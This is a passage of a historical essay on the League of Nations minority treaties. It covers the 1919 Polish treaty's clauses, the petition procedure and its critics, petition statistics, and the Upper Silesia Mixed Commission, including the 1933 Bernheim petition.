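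Article 8 let minorities run schools, charities and religious institutions at their own expense and in their own language. It also promised them the same treatment as other nationals "in law and in fact", which covered unfair application of a fair statute. Article 9 required the state to provide primary teaching in a minority's language where a "considerable proportion" of the inhabitants spoke it, although the state could make Polish a compulsory subject. Minorities in such places were also to receive an "equitable share" of public spending on education, religion and charity. For German speakers, Article 9 applied only in territory that had belonged to Germany in August 1914. Germans near Poznań could therefore claim German-language state schooling for their children, but Germans in Łódź, formerly under Russia, could not.

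The treaty put no figure on "considerable", "adequate" or "equitable". A town council and a minority could disagree in good faith about whether 15 percent of the population was "considerable", and the treaty contained no rule for deciding.

Articles 10 and 11 concerned Jews alone. Committees appointed by local Jewish communities would distribute the Jewish schools' share of public funds and manage the schools under the general control of the state. Jews could not be compelled to break their Sabbath or attend court on it, except where military service, national defence or public order required it. Poland also declared that it intended to hold no elections on Saturdays. The British delegation had wanted a right for Jews to trade on Sundays, since an observant shopkeeper would otherwise lose two days of trade a week, but the treaty did not include one.

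The treaty came closer to the British and French position in the dispute between civil and national rights. It refers mostly to persons "who belong to" minorities, and it gave no minority a parliament or a legal personality of its own. The school committees were the main concession to the idea that a community could hold rights as a body. Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister and president of the conference, assured Paderewski that even these clauses did not recognise the Jews as a separate political community. His covering letter of 24 June appears in the American Journal of International Law as *Letter Addressed to M. Paderewski by the President of the Conference* (1919).

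Article 1 required Poland to treat Articles 2 to 8 as fundamental laws that no other law or official action could override. Articles 9 to 11, which covered public schooling and the Jews, did not have this status in Poland, so their protection depended on the League.

### Article 12

Article 12 began by declaring the preceding articles "obligations of international concern" so far as they affected members of racial, religious or linguistic minorities. Poland could therefore no longer answer a complaint about Ukrainian schools by calling them a purely domestic matter. Because the declaration was limited to minorities, a member of the Polish majority whose liberty the state violated had no claim on the League, although Article 2 covered him too.

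The obligations were then to stand "under the guarantee of the League of Nations". In his letter, Clemenceau explained why the powers no longer offered the guarantee themselves. He wrote that the old arrangement had proved ineffective and might have given the great powers a right to interfere in a country's affairs for political purposes. The first reason fairly describes what had happened in Romania.

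A majority of the Council could agree to modify the obligations, which was an unusually easy route because the Council normally needed unanimity. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan undertook in advance to accept any modification the majority approved, so no single power could block a change. It is less clear whether a majority could abolish the obligations altogether. The United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities under the League of Nations* (1947) leaves the question open but observes that the texts mention only modification, which seems different from abrogation.

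Any member of the Council could bring a breach, or the danger of one, to the Council's attention. The Council could then "take such action and give such direction" as it thought proper and effective. This wording allowed almost any response, but it did not oblige the Council to act.

Under the last paragraph, if Poland and a Council member disagreed about the law or the facts, the member could demand that the dispute go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, whose decision would be final. Poland consented to this in advance, so it could not block a case by refusing to appear.

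If Poland closed the German primary schools in a district where Article 9 applied, the parents could write to the League in Geneva, but only a government with a seat on the Council could raise the matter there. Poland would then have a vote on the Council and could block a resolution against itself. A single Council member, such as Britain, could avoid that obstacle by taking the case to the Court. In the terms of the nineteenth-century guarantees, the right to accuse or sue was several, meaning that each member could exercise it alone, but the Council could act only collectively.

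Enforcement therefore depended on a government's willingness to bring a case. Berthelot's report to the great powers counted this among the precautions that respected the feelings and interests of the states bound by the treaties, since cases would come from a member of the Council "and not by the direct appeal of the Minorities". The Alliance Israélite had proposed a right of complaint, but the treaty did not include it. Clemenceau hoped that the Court would take disputes out of politics. It might do so once a case had begun, but a government deciding whether to sue Poland would also consider trade, alliances and its own minorities.

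### The seventeen states and territories

The Polish treaty became the model for the others. According to the 1947 United Nations study, seventeen states or self-governing territories accepted minority duties, most of them on broadly the same terms. The United Nations' *Study of the Legal Validity of the Undertakings Concerning Minorities* (1950) gives the dates of these undertakings and also lists a separate 1924 convention for Memel, a mainly German-speaking port that had passed to Lithuania.

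| How the duties arose | States and territories |
|---|---|
| Peace treaty with a defeated state | Austria (September 1919), Bulgaria (November 1919), Hungary (June 1920), Turkey (July 1923) |
| Separate minority treaty with the Allied powers | Poland (June 1919), Czechoslovakia (September 1919), the Serb-Croat-Slovene State, later Yugoslavia (September 1919), Romania (December 1919), Greece (August 1920) |
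| Declaration to the League Council, or agreement approved by it | Finland, for the Åland Islands only (June 1921), Albania (October 1921), Lithuania (May 1922), Latvia (July 1923), Estonia (September 1923), Iraq (May 1932) |
| Convention for a particular territory | Free City of Danzig (November 1920), Germany, for its part of Upper Silesia only (May 1922) |

The declarations were meant to be a condition of admission to the League. In December 1920 the Assembly asked Albania and the Baltic and Caucasian states to accept the principles of the minority treaties if they were admitted. But only Iraq gave its undertaking before it joined. Latvia and Estonia had been members for nearly two years when they made theirs. By then the League had already granted them the membership they most wanted, as the powers had granted Romania recognition in 1880.

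Germany was the only great power on the list, and its duties covered part of one province for fifteen years. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the United States and Soviet Russia accepted no such duties. Neither did Belgium or Denmark, although both had gained territory from Germany.

### The quarrel over unequal duties

The states concerned had protested before any of these treaties existed. At a plenary session on 31 May 1919, the conference discussed the draft peace treaty with Austria, which required several of Austria's neighbours to accept whatever minority protection the great powers considered necessary. The Office of the Historian's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 8, Plenary Session of May 31, 1919* (1919) records the objections of Ion Brătianu, the Romanian prime minister. He said that Romania would accept any rule that all members of the League accepted for themselves,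 but no special regime. He warned that a minority which owed its liberties to outsiders would feel no gratitude to its own state and would look abroad for protection. He added that Russia had once claimed to protect the Christians of Turkey, and that this had led to Turkey's dissolution.

Clemenceau answered that nobody meant to humiliate Romania and that the League would be in control. Brătianu pointed out that the draft named the great powers instead, and Clemenceau admitted this.

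President Wilson then gave the fullest defence of the powers' position. He said the great powers had won the war, and their armies and navies would be the final guarantee of the peace. Romania and Serbia were asking them to uphold large territorial gains, and expected the United States to send forces if anyone broke the settlement. He argued that the guarantors were therefore entitled to remove likely causes of war before they took on that risk. He thought nothing was more likely to disturb the peace than the treatment minorities might receive in some circumstances.

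Wilson's argument about the terms on which one state should guarantee another's borders is reasonable, but it does not explain why Italy should be exempt, as Brătianu noted in his reply. Italy was also gaining territory, with hundreds of thousands of German and Slavic speakers. Wilson's argument also depended on the United States accepting the burden he described. He sent the Polish treaty to the Senate on 29 August 1919, but the Senate never considered it, and the United States also stayed out of the League. Poland and the other states therefore kept their duties after the country that had argued hardest for those duties had withdrawn its support.

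Clemenceau's letter relied more on precedent. The powers had attached conditions when they created or enlarged the Netherlands, Greece, Serbia and Romania, and Poland owed its independence to their sacrifices. The precedents showed that the practice was old, but small states could reply that it had always been unequal. His better argument was that the powers were transferring large populations to new rulers in 1919 after "long years of bitter hostility", and that people who knew from the beginning that they had protection might accept the change more easily.

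Brătianu's most awkward point for the powers concerned the League's founding document, the Covenant. An early draft had included an article promising religious freedom in every member state. Brătianu said the powers had dropped it because it infringed state sovereignty, and he asked them to show Romania's sovereignty the same consideration.

His own government's record weakened his case. He told the conference that Romania already assured all its citizens full equality, and offered a one-sentence clause giving minorities rights equal to those of "other Roumanian citizens". But the clause did not settle who was a citizen, and Romania had used that question to make Article 44 ineffective. At the same session, Paderewski promised Poland's minorities the liberties that the great states of the West granted to theirs. This might have given them much less than Article 9 did, since France, for example,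 provided no state schooling in minority languages.

A single rule for all League members would have answered the charge of discrimination, and the states bound by the treaties later campaigned for one. The great powers had already refused such a rule in 1919, so without treaties that bound only some states, the minorities of eastern Europe would probably have had no protection.

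## How the League handled minority petitions, 1920 to 1939

Any member of the Council could report a breach of the Polish treaty or the others like it. According to the 1947 United Nations study, no member ever opened a Council case this way on its own initiative. Arthur Balfour, a British delegate, had warned the Council in October 1920 that protecting a minority would require one member to take on the duty of accusing another state. Sweden did press some minority cases. The Women's International League's *Minorities and the League of Nations* (1929) records a London conference at which Erwin Loewenfeld, a German, said that the accused governments had treated Sweden's actions as hostile and that later trade negotiations had suffered.

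On 22 October 1920, the League Council adopted a report by Tommaso Tittoni, the Italian delegate. Tittoni accepted that minorities, and states without a Council seat, could send the League petitions about treaty breaches. But a petition would only supply information and could not have "the legal effect of putting the matter before the Council". Petitioners were not parties to a case and had no right to a hearing or a decision.

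The treaties did not mention petitions. Stone (1932) points out in *Procedure Under the Minorities Treaties* that they also did not mention the committees that examined petitions or the Minorities Section, the League officials who prepared the work. The Council created almost all of this procedure by its own resolutions. Minorities therefore received more than the treaties required, but had no right to insist on it.

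### The receivability test and the government's reply

Any person or group could petition the League, and the Secretary-General, who headed its staff, first decided whether the petition was receivable. Under rules of September 1923, a petition had to concern rights protected by the treaties and could not ask for the minority's separation from the state. It also had to come from a named and reliable source, avoid violent language, and raise something not covered by a recent petition.

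None of these conditions concerned the truth of the complaint. *Protection of Minorities*, an account by the League Secretariat, describes a lenient approach to language, with allowances for uneducated petitioners. Even so, officials turned away about half of the roughly 350 petitions they received in the 1920s, excluding those from Upper Silesia, which had its own procedure.

An accused government could also challenge the Secretary-General's decision to accept a petition. Hansard (1930) records two recent challenges, by Lithuania against a petition from Ukrainians and by Yugoslavia against one from Macedonians. A committee of Council members upheld both challenges and dismissed the petitions. Yugoslavia maintained that its Macedonians were Serbs, so it had a strong interest in stopping their complaint before anyone examined it.

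If a petition passed the test, the government concerned saw it next. *Poland's Strategy to Neutralize the German Minority's Petitions* (Chałupczak, 2012) reports that the Council adopted this rule in June 1921, after Poland and Czechoslovakia had pressed for it. The government had three weeks to say whether it would comment and two months to send its comments. Except in urgent cases, Council members received the petition and the comments together. From 1923 the other League members no longer received copies automatically.

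The petitioners did not receive the reply either, so they could not correct it. René Brunet, a French professor who went to Geneva on behalf of a minority in Czechoslovakia, managed to get one copy of the government's reply there and another from Prague, and the two copies differed.

### The Committee of Three

A committee of the Council's president and two members he chose then examined the petition. The Council set up these Committees of Three in October 1920, with a new one for each case. In June 1925 it barred the accused state, its neighbours and the minority's kin state from sitting on them. Germany, which joined the Council in 1926, therefore could not help examine petitions from German minorities. The rule made the committees more impartial but excluded the government most willing to press those cases.

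The committee's formal task was to decide whether the Council should take up the matter. It worked from a memorandum in which the Minorities Section compared the petition with the government's reply and set aside complaints that fell outside the treaty. The Section followed about twenty newspapers from the countries concerned, and its officials visited those countries when their governments invited them. No committee heard a petitioner in person or sent anyone to investigate.

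Committee members also had little time, because many were foreign ministers who had come to Geneva for other business. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, said that the committees of 1928 had spent 44 hours on 23 petitions. That is an average of less than two hours each for disputes that might depend on a land law or on the number of German-speaking children in a district.

A committee could dismiss the complaint, refer it to the Council or negotiate with the government. Most cases ended in negotiation, because the evidence seldom showed clearly whether a breach had occurred. The Section's director would ask the government for more information or suggest a concession. According to *Protection of Minorities*, the committees also considered how conciliatory the government was and how loyal the minority was. The historian C. A. Macartney told the London conference that the treaties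 simply obliged states to grant certain definite rights and did not oblige minorities to be loyal.

Informal talks could be quicker than a Council debate. Loewenfeld described a case from Marienbad, a spa town in Czechoslovakia, where the authorities had ordered property expropriated for the benefit of ethnic Czechs. The town sent an urgent petition. The committee persuaded the foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, to suspend the order until the country's Supreme Administrative Court could rule on it, whereas a public hearing at Geneva might have come after the property had changed hands.

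### Before the Council

By the Secretariat's count, the Council had settled only fifteen petitions under the ordinary procedure by about 1930. Its meetings and documents were public, so petitioners could finally follow their case but not speak. A rapporteur, a Council member who handled all minority questions for a year at a time, then tried to find terms the government would accept.

He had to do this because the accused government sat as a voting member and could block any decision. If that government later broke its promise, the minority could send another petition and begin again.

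Public pressure nevertheless produced some results. Poland paid 2.7 million zloty to 500 settlers of German origin, an average of 5,400 each, and Romania paid 700,000 gold francs after a complaint about Hungarian landowners. Governments could agree to such payments without admitting that they had broken a treaty.

### The dispute over quiet diplomacy

The British foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, had served on many of the committees and thought they worked well. He argued that a government could make concessions far more easily under private pressure than in public. The Secretariat added that the informal method could be adapted to each case, and that a government sometimes satisfied a petitioner before the committee began its work. According to the United Nations study, many people also feared that irredentists, who wanted to join a minority's territory to its kin state, would use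 any public condemnation as propaganda.

Critics complained mainly that petitioners learned so little. In the 1920s petitioners usually received an acknowledgement and might hear nothing more. The committees kept no formal minutes, so even Stone, a specialist in the procedure, found it hard to identify a particular case. At the London conference, a Dutch speaker quoted a Professor Bovet as saying that if the League lived in a glass house, minority petitions were its "one dark chamber".

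Lucien Wolf, who had helped draft the proposals of 1919, thought the system of Committees of Three was sound and wanted to keep it. But he wanted the League to show petitioners the government's reply and to end secret settlements that the committees did not report to the Council. He argued that secrecy harmed the League as well as the minorities, because it left the committees relying on untested evidence.

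Brunet made the most damaging point, which was that if a committee privately obtained a promise to reopen a village school, the parents might never hear of it. They would not know to complain if the school stayed shut, and the committee had no inspector to send. The original commitment problem then returned, because the government had made a new promise that its intended beneficiaries could not monitor.

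Chamberlain's argument is a good reason to negotiate in private but a much weaker one for hiding the result. Some ministers may have made concessions only because their voters would not find out, but a new school or a returned farm is hard to conceal, and a concession nobody can see is of little use to a minority.

Other critics thought publicity alone would not be enough. Brunet imagined a committee member who agreed that a complaint was right but would not offend a government that had done his country a great service. He and several others wanted a permanent commission of specialists to advise the Council. Their model was the League's Mandates Commission, whose experts examined annual reports on former German and Ottoman territories. Philip Noel-Baker, a British professor, supported the idea. But he thought the existing machinery had worked reasonably well in 1923 and 1924, when Hjalmar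 Branting of Sweden and Lord Robert Cecil of Britain sat on the Council, which would suggest that much depended on who the members were.

### Germany, Poland and the reforms of June 1929

A quarrel between Germany and Poland forced the Council to reconsider. Germany had made itself the champion of minorities at the League. Fink, in *Defender of Minorities*, attributes this to a mixture of hopes for revising the borders, ethnic arrogance and real concern for Germans abroad. Poland regarded the petitions of its German minority as a tool of Germany's border policy.

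Poland used petitions in much the same way. Chałupczak, working from Polish archives, shows that the foreign ministry in Warsaw supervised complaints by Poles in Germany, most of them under the separate Upper Silesian procedure. Polish diplomats drafted the petitions and helped decide when to send them. One of their rules was not to demand anything that Poland would refuse to its own Germans. Chałupczak also writes that Germany stepped up its petitions in 1929, partly to damage Poland's chances of re-election to the Council. The main organisation of Poles in Germany answered with eight petitions of its own. The rivalry gave each government an excuse to dismiss complaints backed by the other, even though such complaints could still be true.

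The quarrel became public at the Council's meeting in Lugano in December 1928. August Zaleski, the Polish foreign minister, attacked the main German organisation in Polish Upper Silesia. His German counterpart, Gustav Stresemann, banged the table and promised to raise the whole question of minorities. Raoul Dandurand, the Canadian delegate, himself a French-speaking Catholic, announced that he would propose changes to the procedure.

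In March 1929 Dandurand proposed that every state on the Council sit on the committee for each petition, and that minorities first send their complaints to their own government. He had taken the second proposal from a Polish memorandum of 1923. Complaining first to the government might have settled small grievances at home, but Wolf objected that it would expose petitioners to pressure from the government they were accusing. Stresemann wanted interested states to take part in examining petitions, and wanted the League to consider how it could fulfil its guarantee when nobody had petitioned.

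The Council referred the proposals to Chamberlain, Mineichiro Adatci of Japan and José Quiñones de León of Spain, who advised it to reject the main ones. They argued that putting the whole Council on each committee would in effect bring the case before the Council too early, and that the German plan would let a state with a stake in the outcome intervene directly.

Adatci then offered a compromise, which the Council adopted on 13 June 1929. Its six changes were modest:

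- The Secretary-General would tell petitioners if their petition was not receivable.
- In exceptional cases, the president could add two more members to a committee.
- Committees would meet between Council sessions when necessary.
- They would explain to the rest of the Council by letter why they had closed a case.
- They would consider publishing the result, if the government concerned agreed.
- The League would publish yearly statistics.

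The letters addressed part of Wolf's criticism, because other Council members could now see how a committee had settled a case and could still take it up themselves. But the accused government could prevent the petitioners from seeing the result. Zaleski endorsed the compromise. Stresemann accepted it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Compromises on Minorities Protection Procedure*, only as a temporary substitute for a plan that would give minorities either direct access to the Council or a representative when it discussed their complaint. He died that October without obtaining either.

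### The Ukrainian petitions of 1930 to 1932

A much graver case soon tested the revised procedure. In the summer of 1930, Ukrainian nationalists in eastern Galicia, an ethnically mixed region in south-eastern Poland, burned crops and buildings and cut railway and telephone lines. Most of the damaged property belonged to Polish and Jewish civilians. In September the Polish government sent police and then troops into about 450 villages, in an operation known as the "pacification". They searched homes and offices for weapons until the end of November and found more than a thousand rifles. They beat many villagers, wrecked homes and destroyed the stock of Ukrainian cooperatives. The authorities closed several Ukrainian schools. Accounts of the number killed range from none to 35.

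The League of Nations file on the resulting petitions begins on 8 October 1930, while the raids continued. The petitions passed the receivability test, and in January 1931 the Council's president, the British foreign secretary Arthur Henderson, formed a committee with the Italian and Norwegian delegates. It met once before the Council session ended and planned to continue in London (Hansard, 29 January 1931). On 18 September the committee made the unusual decision to refer the case to the Council (Hansard, 21 September 1931).

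The Council closed the matter on 30 January 1932, sixteen months after the raids began. The League disapproved of the Polish authorities' methods, but it also blamed Ukrainian extremists for deliberately provoking them. It concluded that Poland did not have a policy of persecuting its Ukrainians.

There was evidence for that conclusion. The sabotage was real, and nationalists had hoped for harsh reprisals that would discredit moderate Ukrainian parties. But the Council could not have reached the opposite conclusion unless Poland had agreed to condemn itself. The villagers had no seat on the Council, and the committee did not go to Galicia to question them. The delay also mattered, because the police in Galicia had finished their operation before the committee first met. At Marienbad the League had acted before the harm was done.

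In February 1932, Ukrainian members of the Polish parliament submitted another complaint, about the settlement of Polish colonists in Ukrainian and Belarusian districts. The Secretary-General treated it as urgent and sent it to the Council's members at once, according to Hansard for 17 February 1932. That May, three years after the reforms, a member of parliament in Britain, one of the Council's leading member states, asked which Ukrainian petitions the League was considering. Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, replied that he could not say, because the rules allowed publicity only after a committee had finished (Hansard, 9 May 1932).

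### What the statistics show

The yearly figures published under the 1929 reform run from June to the following May. The United Nations study collected them.

| Year | Received | Not receivable | Receivable | Concluded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1929–30 | 57 | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| 1930–31 | 204 | 131 | 73 | 32 |
| 1931–32 | 101 | 21 | 80 | 48 |
| 1932–33 | 57 | 20 | 37 | 37 |
| 1933–34 | 68 | 18 | 50 | 46 |
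| 1934–35 | 46 | 9 | 35 | 37 |
| 1935–36 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 51 |
| 1936–37 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 1937–38 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 1938–39 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 585 | 245 | 338 | 298 |

Officials rejected about 42 percent of all petitions before anyone considered their substance, and nearly two-thirds in the peak year of 1930–31. Petitioners may have withdrawn the two petitions missing from the total for 1934–35. The committees concluded 298 cases, but some of these had begun before June 1929, so subtracting 298 from 338 does not give the number left unfinished.

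"Concluded" includes both dismissals and settlements. The best evidence of the proportions is an answer that Anthony Eden, then British foreign secretary, gave in July 1937 (Hansard 1937). He counted 122 receivable petitions from 1932 to 1936, of which 16, or about 13 percent, had reached the Council's agenda. The League had decided 105 of the 122. About two-thirds of those closed without proof of a breach, and in the rest the petitioners had received "some form of satisfaction". Eden left out petitions that only added to earlier ones, so his totals do not match the League's.

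"Some form of satisfaction" could mean a reopened school or an unkept promise, and Eden did not say who had judged the outcome. A finding of no proven breach does not show that the complaint was false, because the committees could not investigate locally. Each petition also counts as one, whether it came from one family or concerned hundreds of villages. Earlier figures are even less certain. Henderson told the Commons on 29 April 1931 that the Council had decided eight petitions under the ordinary procedure (Hansard), but the Secretariat had already counted fifteen.

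The largest gap in the petition figures is that they leave out people who never petitioned. Speakers at the London conference said that Macedonians in Greece and Yugoslavia were afraid to complain to the League. A fall in petitions could therefore mean better treatment, but it could also mean fear or lost confidence in the League, which was failing when petitions declined after 1933. The figures also don't measure abuses that a government avoided because it expected a petition.

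The United Nations study describes this preventive effect as the Council's real aim, and concludes that minorities did not live under a regime of persecution and oppression anywhere. That is difficult to accept for Galicia in the autumn of 1930, and the study gives little evidence for such a broad claim. Its explanation of why some minorities were treated well is more persuasive. It treats the petition procedure as a secondary cause and gives most of the credit to liberal government in countries such as Czechoslovakia and to the influence of the wartime Allies, who dominated the League while they still broadly agreed that states should respect minority rights.

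## The Upper Silesia Convention and its Mixed Commission, 1922 to 1937

Petitions from Upper Silesia had their own procedure because this was the one region where Germany, like Poland, owed duties to minorities under League guarantee. Most of its people spoke Polish or a related dialect natively, but the region had not belonged to the Polish crown since the fourteenth century. It was also Germany's largest industrial area after the Ruhr. The Allies at first meant to give all of it to Poland. Germany objected that it could not pay reparations without the region, Britain took Germany's side against France, and the Allies settled on a plebiscite instead.

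On 20 March 1921, 59.6 percent of the voters chose Germany, according to Erpelding's *Local International Adjudication*. The Allies had intended to draw the border according to the local results. The countryside could be divided this way, but the towns and the industrial district were too mixed for a continuous line, and any border there would separate mines and factories that depended on each other. Polish insurgents and German paramilitaries fought before and after the vote. The French troops who were supposed to keep order backed the Poles more or less openly, while the British and Italians tolerated the Germans.

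The Allies could not agree on a border and passed the question to the League Council. Jean Monnet, the League's deputy secretary-general, and his staff worked out a plan that split the industrial district between Germany and Poland, and the Allies accepted it in October 1921. The plan required the two states to sign a convention that would protect the region's economy and the rights of its inhabitants for fifteen years.

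### Why both states accepted

Neither government had much choice. Felix Calonder, a former president of Switzerland, chaired the negotiations and could cast the deciding vote if the two sides disagreed, though he never had to. The fifteen-year term, meant to give people and businesses time to adjust, also came from the Allies. The Treaty of Versailles had already obliged Poland to let Upper Silesian mines export to Germany for that long.

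But each state also had something to gain. Karch (2013), in *A Jewish "Nature Preserve"*, cites estimates of 250,000 to 370,000 Germans on the Polish side of the new border. Even more people on the German side spoke Polish or both languages, though fewer of them were active in Polish national life. Poland already had duties to its minorities throughout the country, and the convention gave it a new claim on Germany. Germany gained protection for property as well as people. The last obstacle in the talks was Poland's wish to expropriate German owners, and the final text restricted such expropriation.

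The two states signed the convention in Geneva on 15 May 1922. It had 606 articles, against 440 in the Treaty of Versailles. The drafters copied most of the minority clauses from the Polish treaty of 1919, including those on Jewish schools and the Sabbath, as Czechowska (2024) notes in *Konwencja genewska z 1922 r. a niemieckie prześladowania antyżydowskie na Górnym Śląsku*. They added machinery for enforcing these clauses within the region.

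### The offices, the commission and the tribunal

Each government set up a Minorities Office in its part of Upper Silesia. A person with a complaint normally went to the ordinary authorities first and then to this office. If the office could not satisfy the complainant, it had to send the case to the president of the Mixed Commission in Katowice, on the Polish side. Calonder held that post for the full fifteen years. The commission also had two German and two Polish members, often politicians or diplomats who took instructions from their governments, but they had no vote on minority petitions.

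Calonder sent petitioners the government's reply and asked for their answer, whereas petitioners at Geneva did not see the reply. *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding, 2017) reports that he then held a hearing in almost every case, and that he could inspect the place concerned and question witnesses under oath. If he could not arrange a settlement, he could issue a written opinion with reasons, much like a court judgment. The Minorities Office then had twenty days to tell him whether and how the authorities had settled the matter, while the Committees of Three had no comparable way to check whether a promise had been kept.

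Calonder's opinions were not binding. During the negotiations he had asked for the power to make "recommendations", but both governments feared that even that word might imply a legal duty, so they replaced it with "advisory opinion". He partly made up for this with Article 585, which let him draw a government's attention to any breach he noticed. He turned it into a fast procedure for urgent cases, such as attacks on members of a minority, so that petitioners could come to him without waiting for the Minorities Office.

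Members of minorities could also petition the League Council directly, and the Council then had to consider the petition in public even if none of its members had taken it up. According to the United Nations study, no other minority had this right. The Council struggled with these petitions because many concerned a verbal insult or one employee's dismissal. In April 1929, Germany and Poland agreed that the Council could send minor cases back to the local authorities.

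The Arbitral Tribunal sat across the border in Beuthen, now Bytom, under Georges Kaeckenbeeck, a Belgian lawyer who was barely thirty when he took the post. Its other two judges, a German and a Pole, were independent of their governments. The Tribunal ruled on property rights acquired before the partition, on nationality and residence, and on the permits that let residents cross the new frontier. Its awards were binding, and courts in both countries had to follow the published awards or refer the question back to the Tribunal.

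In 1928, two owners of a tobacco factory in Katowice claimed compensation because a Polish state monopoly had forced them to close. One of them, Groß, was a Polish citizen, and Poland argued that nobody could sue his own state before an international tribunal. The Tribunal held that he could, because the convention did not distinguish between claimants by nationality.

| Body | Who brought cases | Result | Cases by July 1937 |
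|---|---|---|---:|
| President of the Mixed Commission, main procedure | Members of minorities and their associations | Settlement or advisory opinion | 2,283 |
| President of the Mixed Commission, fast procedure | Members of minorities, or the president himself | Negotiation with the authorities | 1,180 |
| Full Mixed Commission | The two governments | Binding resolution | 18 |
| Arbitral Tribunal | Mostly private persons | Binding award | 3,726 decided, 227 pending |

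The strongest remedy thus covered property and residence. A German in Katowice could get an award against Poland if he lost a business concession, but only an opinion if he lost a public job because he was German.

### What the petitions achieved

Of the 2,283 petitions in the main procedure, the German minority sent 1,613, the Polish minority 522 and Jews in German Upper Silesia 148. Calonder settled 1,929 of them, or 84 percent, by agreement. He issued opinions in 127, and 227 remained unresolved. The League in Geneva received fewer than half as many petitions under all the minority treaties together between the wars.

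The Germans on the Polish side were richer than the Poles on the German side and had a stronger national organisation, the Deutscher Volksbund, which could prepare cases for its members. Karch adds that thousands of them joined mass petitions against Polish school laws. The totals therefore do not show that Poland behaved three times as badly as Germany. A petitioner whose case was "settled" may also have accepted less than the treaty promised him, because he was facing his own government.

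Calonder did some of his work outside the petition process. In 1925 he pressed the German regional government to hire Polish-speaking civil servants so that Poles would not need to file formal complaints. His written opinions could be bold. When a publicly owned insurance company in Polish Upper Silesia dismissed several doctors for poor Polish, under a language rule that applied to everyone, he held that this was still discrimination because in practice the rule excluded members of the minority.

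The authorities rejected many of the opinions, and the Council did not always support him. When Poland refused to give minority schools bilingual forms, he ruled that gaps in the convention should be filled to meet the minority's needs. On appeal, the Council preferred to rely on the goodwill of the national authorities.

Both minorities came under considerable pressure. In the summer of 1922, armed civilians on each side of the border attacked and expelled people from the other nation. The commission brought the two governments together, and they agreed to return refugees, coordinate their police and prosecute offenders. Later, town councils on both sides obstructed plays in the minority language, and Polish local officials used sometimes petty grounds to reduce the number of German schools. The schools dispute went to the Permanent Court and ended only in November 1934, with a compromise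 on language tests.

Many Poles thought Calonder favoured the Germans. He unwisely lived on the estate of a German noble family whose head later led the Volksbund. But Erpelding finds no author who seriously questions his impartiality.

### The Bernheim petition

Jews made up about one percent of Upper Silesia's population, and before 1933 they had little reason to use the convention. In April 1933, Hitler's government organised a boycott of Jewish businesses and began removing Jews from the civil service and the legal profession. Calonder protested to German officials that month, before he had received any Jewish complaints. An internal German memorandum of 7 April maintained that the only minorities in the region were Poles and Germans.

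The convention's text weighed against this reading. It guaranteed equal treatment without distinction of race, language or religion, and its clauses on Jewish schools and the Sabbath would have made no sense if Jews were not a minority. The peacemakers wrote those provisions for Poland in 1919, largely with Polish Jews in mind. In 1922 the convention's drafters made the duties reciprocal, which bound Germany as well.

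Polish diplomats were among the first to notice this. Czechowska shows from Polish archives that on 7 April Anatol Mühlstein, a diplomat in Paris, suggested the idea of a petition to the former French prime minister Paul Painlevé and sent him a copy of the convention with the relevant articles marked. Other Polish officials alerted Jewish groups and newspapers in London. Poland had faced German petitions for years and was glad to do the same to Germany, but it kept its part secret so as not to discredit the campaign. Poland's exact influence on what followed is unknown.

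The Comité des Délégations Juives, an organisation that represented Jewish groups abroad, had lawyers draft the petition before it found anyone to sign it. Only a state party to the convention or a member of the Upper Silesian minority could complain. The lawyers found Franz Bernheim, a German Jew born in Austria, who had worked in the warehouse of a department store in Gleiwitz. The store had advertised that its staff was free of Jews and dismissed him on 30 April. He had since moved to Prague.

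The committee's representatives delivered Bernheim's petition to the League on 17 May 1933. Most of it dealt with the new German laws rather than Bernheim himself. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Bernheim Petition*, the petition asked the League to declare that anti-Jewish measures had no force in Upper Silesia, restore the rights of the Jews there and obtain compensation for them.

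Some German Jews opposed it. The National Union of German Jews, a nationalist group under Max Naumann, telegraphed Geneva that the Jews of Upper Silesia were not a national minority, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Upper Silesian Jews Not National Minority Says German Jewish Body*. Many Jews in Upper Silesia were also reluctant at first, because they felt German and did not want to accuse their own country abroad.

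On 26 May, the German delegate, Friedrich von Keller, tried to prevent a debate. He told the Council that German laws could not override treaties and that any breach in Upper Silesia must be a mistake by junior officials. Seán Lester of Ireland, the Council's rapporteur on minorities, accepted this assurance. On 30 May he recommended that Germany reinstate everyone who had lost a job or a profession for belonging to the minority, and that Bernheim's own claim be handled through the local procedure.

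Keller rejected the report. He argued that Bernheim had lived in the region too briefly to belong to its minority and in any case could not challenge laws that had not been applied to him. The Council, with Germany abstaining, referred both points to three jurists, as the British foreign secretary told the Commons (Hansard 1933).

The jurists found against Germany. On 6 June the Council adopted Lester's report, and Germany and Italy abstained, so the vote counted as unanimous. Keller now promised that Germany would "rectify measures" incompatible with the convention. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency ran the headline *Jews Score Complete Victory over Germany As League Council Adopts Lester Report*, but the Council's legal powers did not extend beyond the former plebiscite area, which held only about 9,000 of Germany's Jews. René Massigli, the French delegate, conceded this and said that public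 opinion would not be satisfied with "a regional solution".

### How Germany suspended its anti-Jewish laws

For months, little improved in Upper Silesia. Germany told the League on 30 September that it had restored the Jews' rights, but Jews in the region kept petitioning about discrimination. In October, Germany announced it was leaving the League, and local Jews could no longer expect much help from the Council.

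Calonder went on negotiating, reached a settlement in Bernheim's case and took up 47 other cases of Jews dismissed from their jobs. Sixteen of these people got their jobs back, 23 reached settlements and eight cases remained unresolved. On 8 August 1934, at Calonder's suggestion, the head of the provincial administration proclaimed that laws and orders issued since 1 April 1933, and any issued in the future, had no force in the area in so far as they discriminated against "non-Aryans".

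The protection therefore also covered Jews in the region against the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935, which elsewhere in Germany took citizenship from Jews and forbade them to marry non-Jewish Germans. Karch describes a couple who met resistance from officials that year, petitioned, and received permission to marry. Jews in the region could also continue kosher slaughter, which the government had banned in the rest of Germany, and a petition led to a local ban on the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

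Officials often enforced these guarantees unwillingly, and Jews still met hostility and exclusion, though less than elsewhere in Germany. Where a person lived could decide a case. When another mixed couple petitioned in April 1937, officials replied that the groom lived in Breslau, outside the protected area. The convention expired with the dispute unresolved.

### After 15 July 1937

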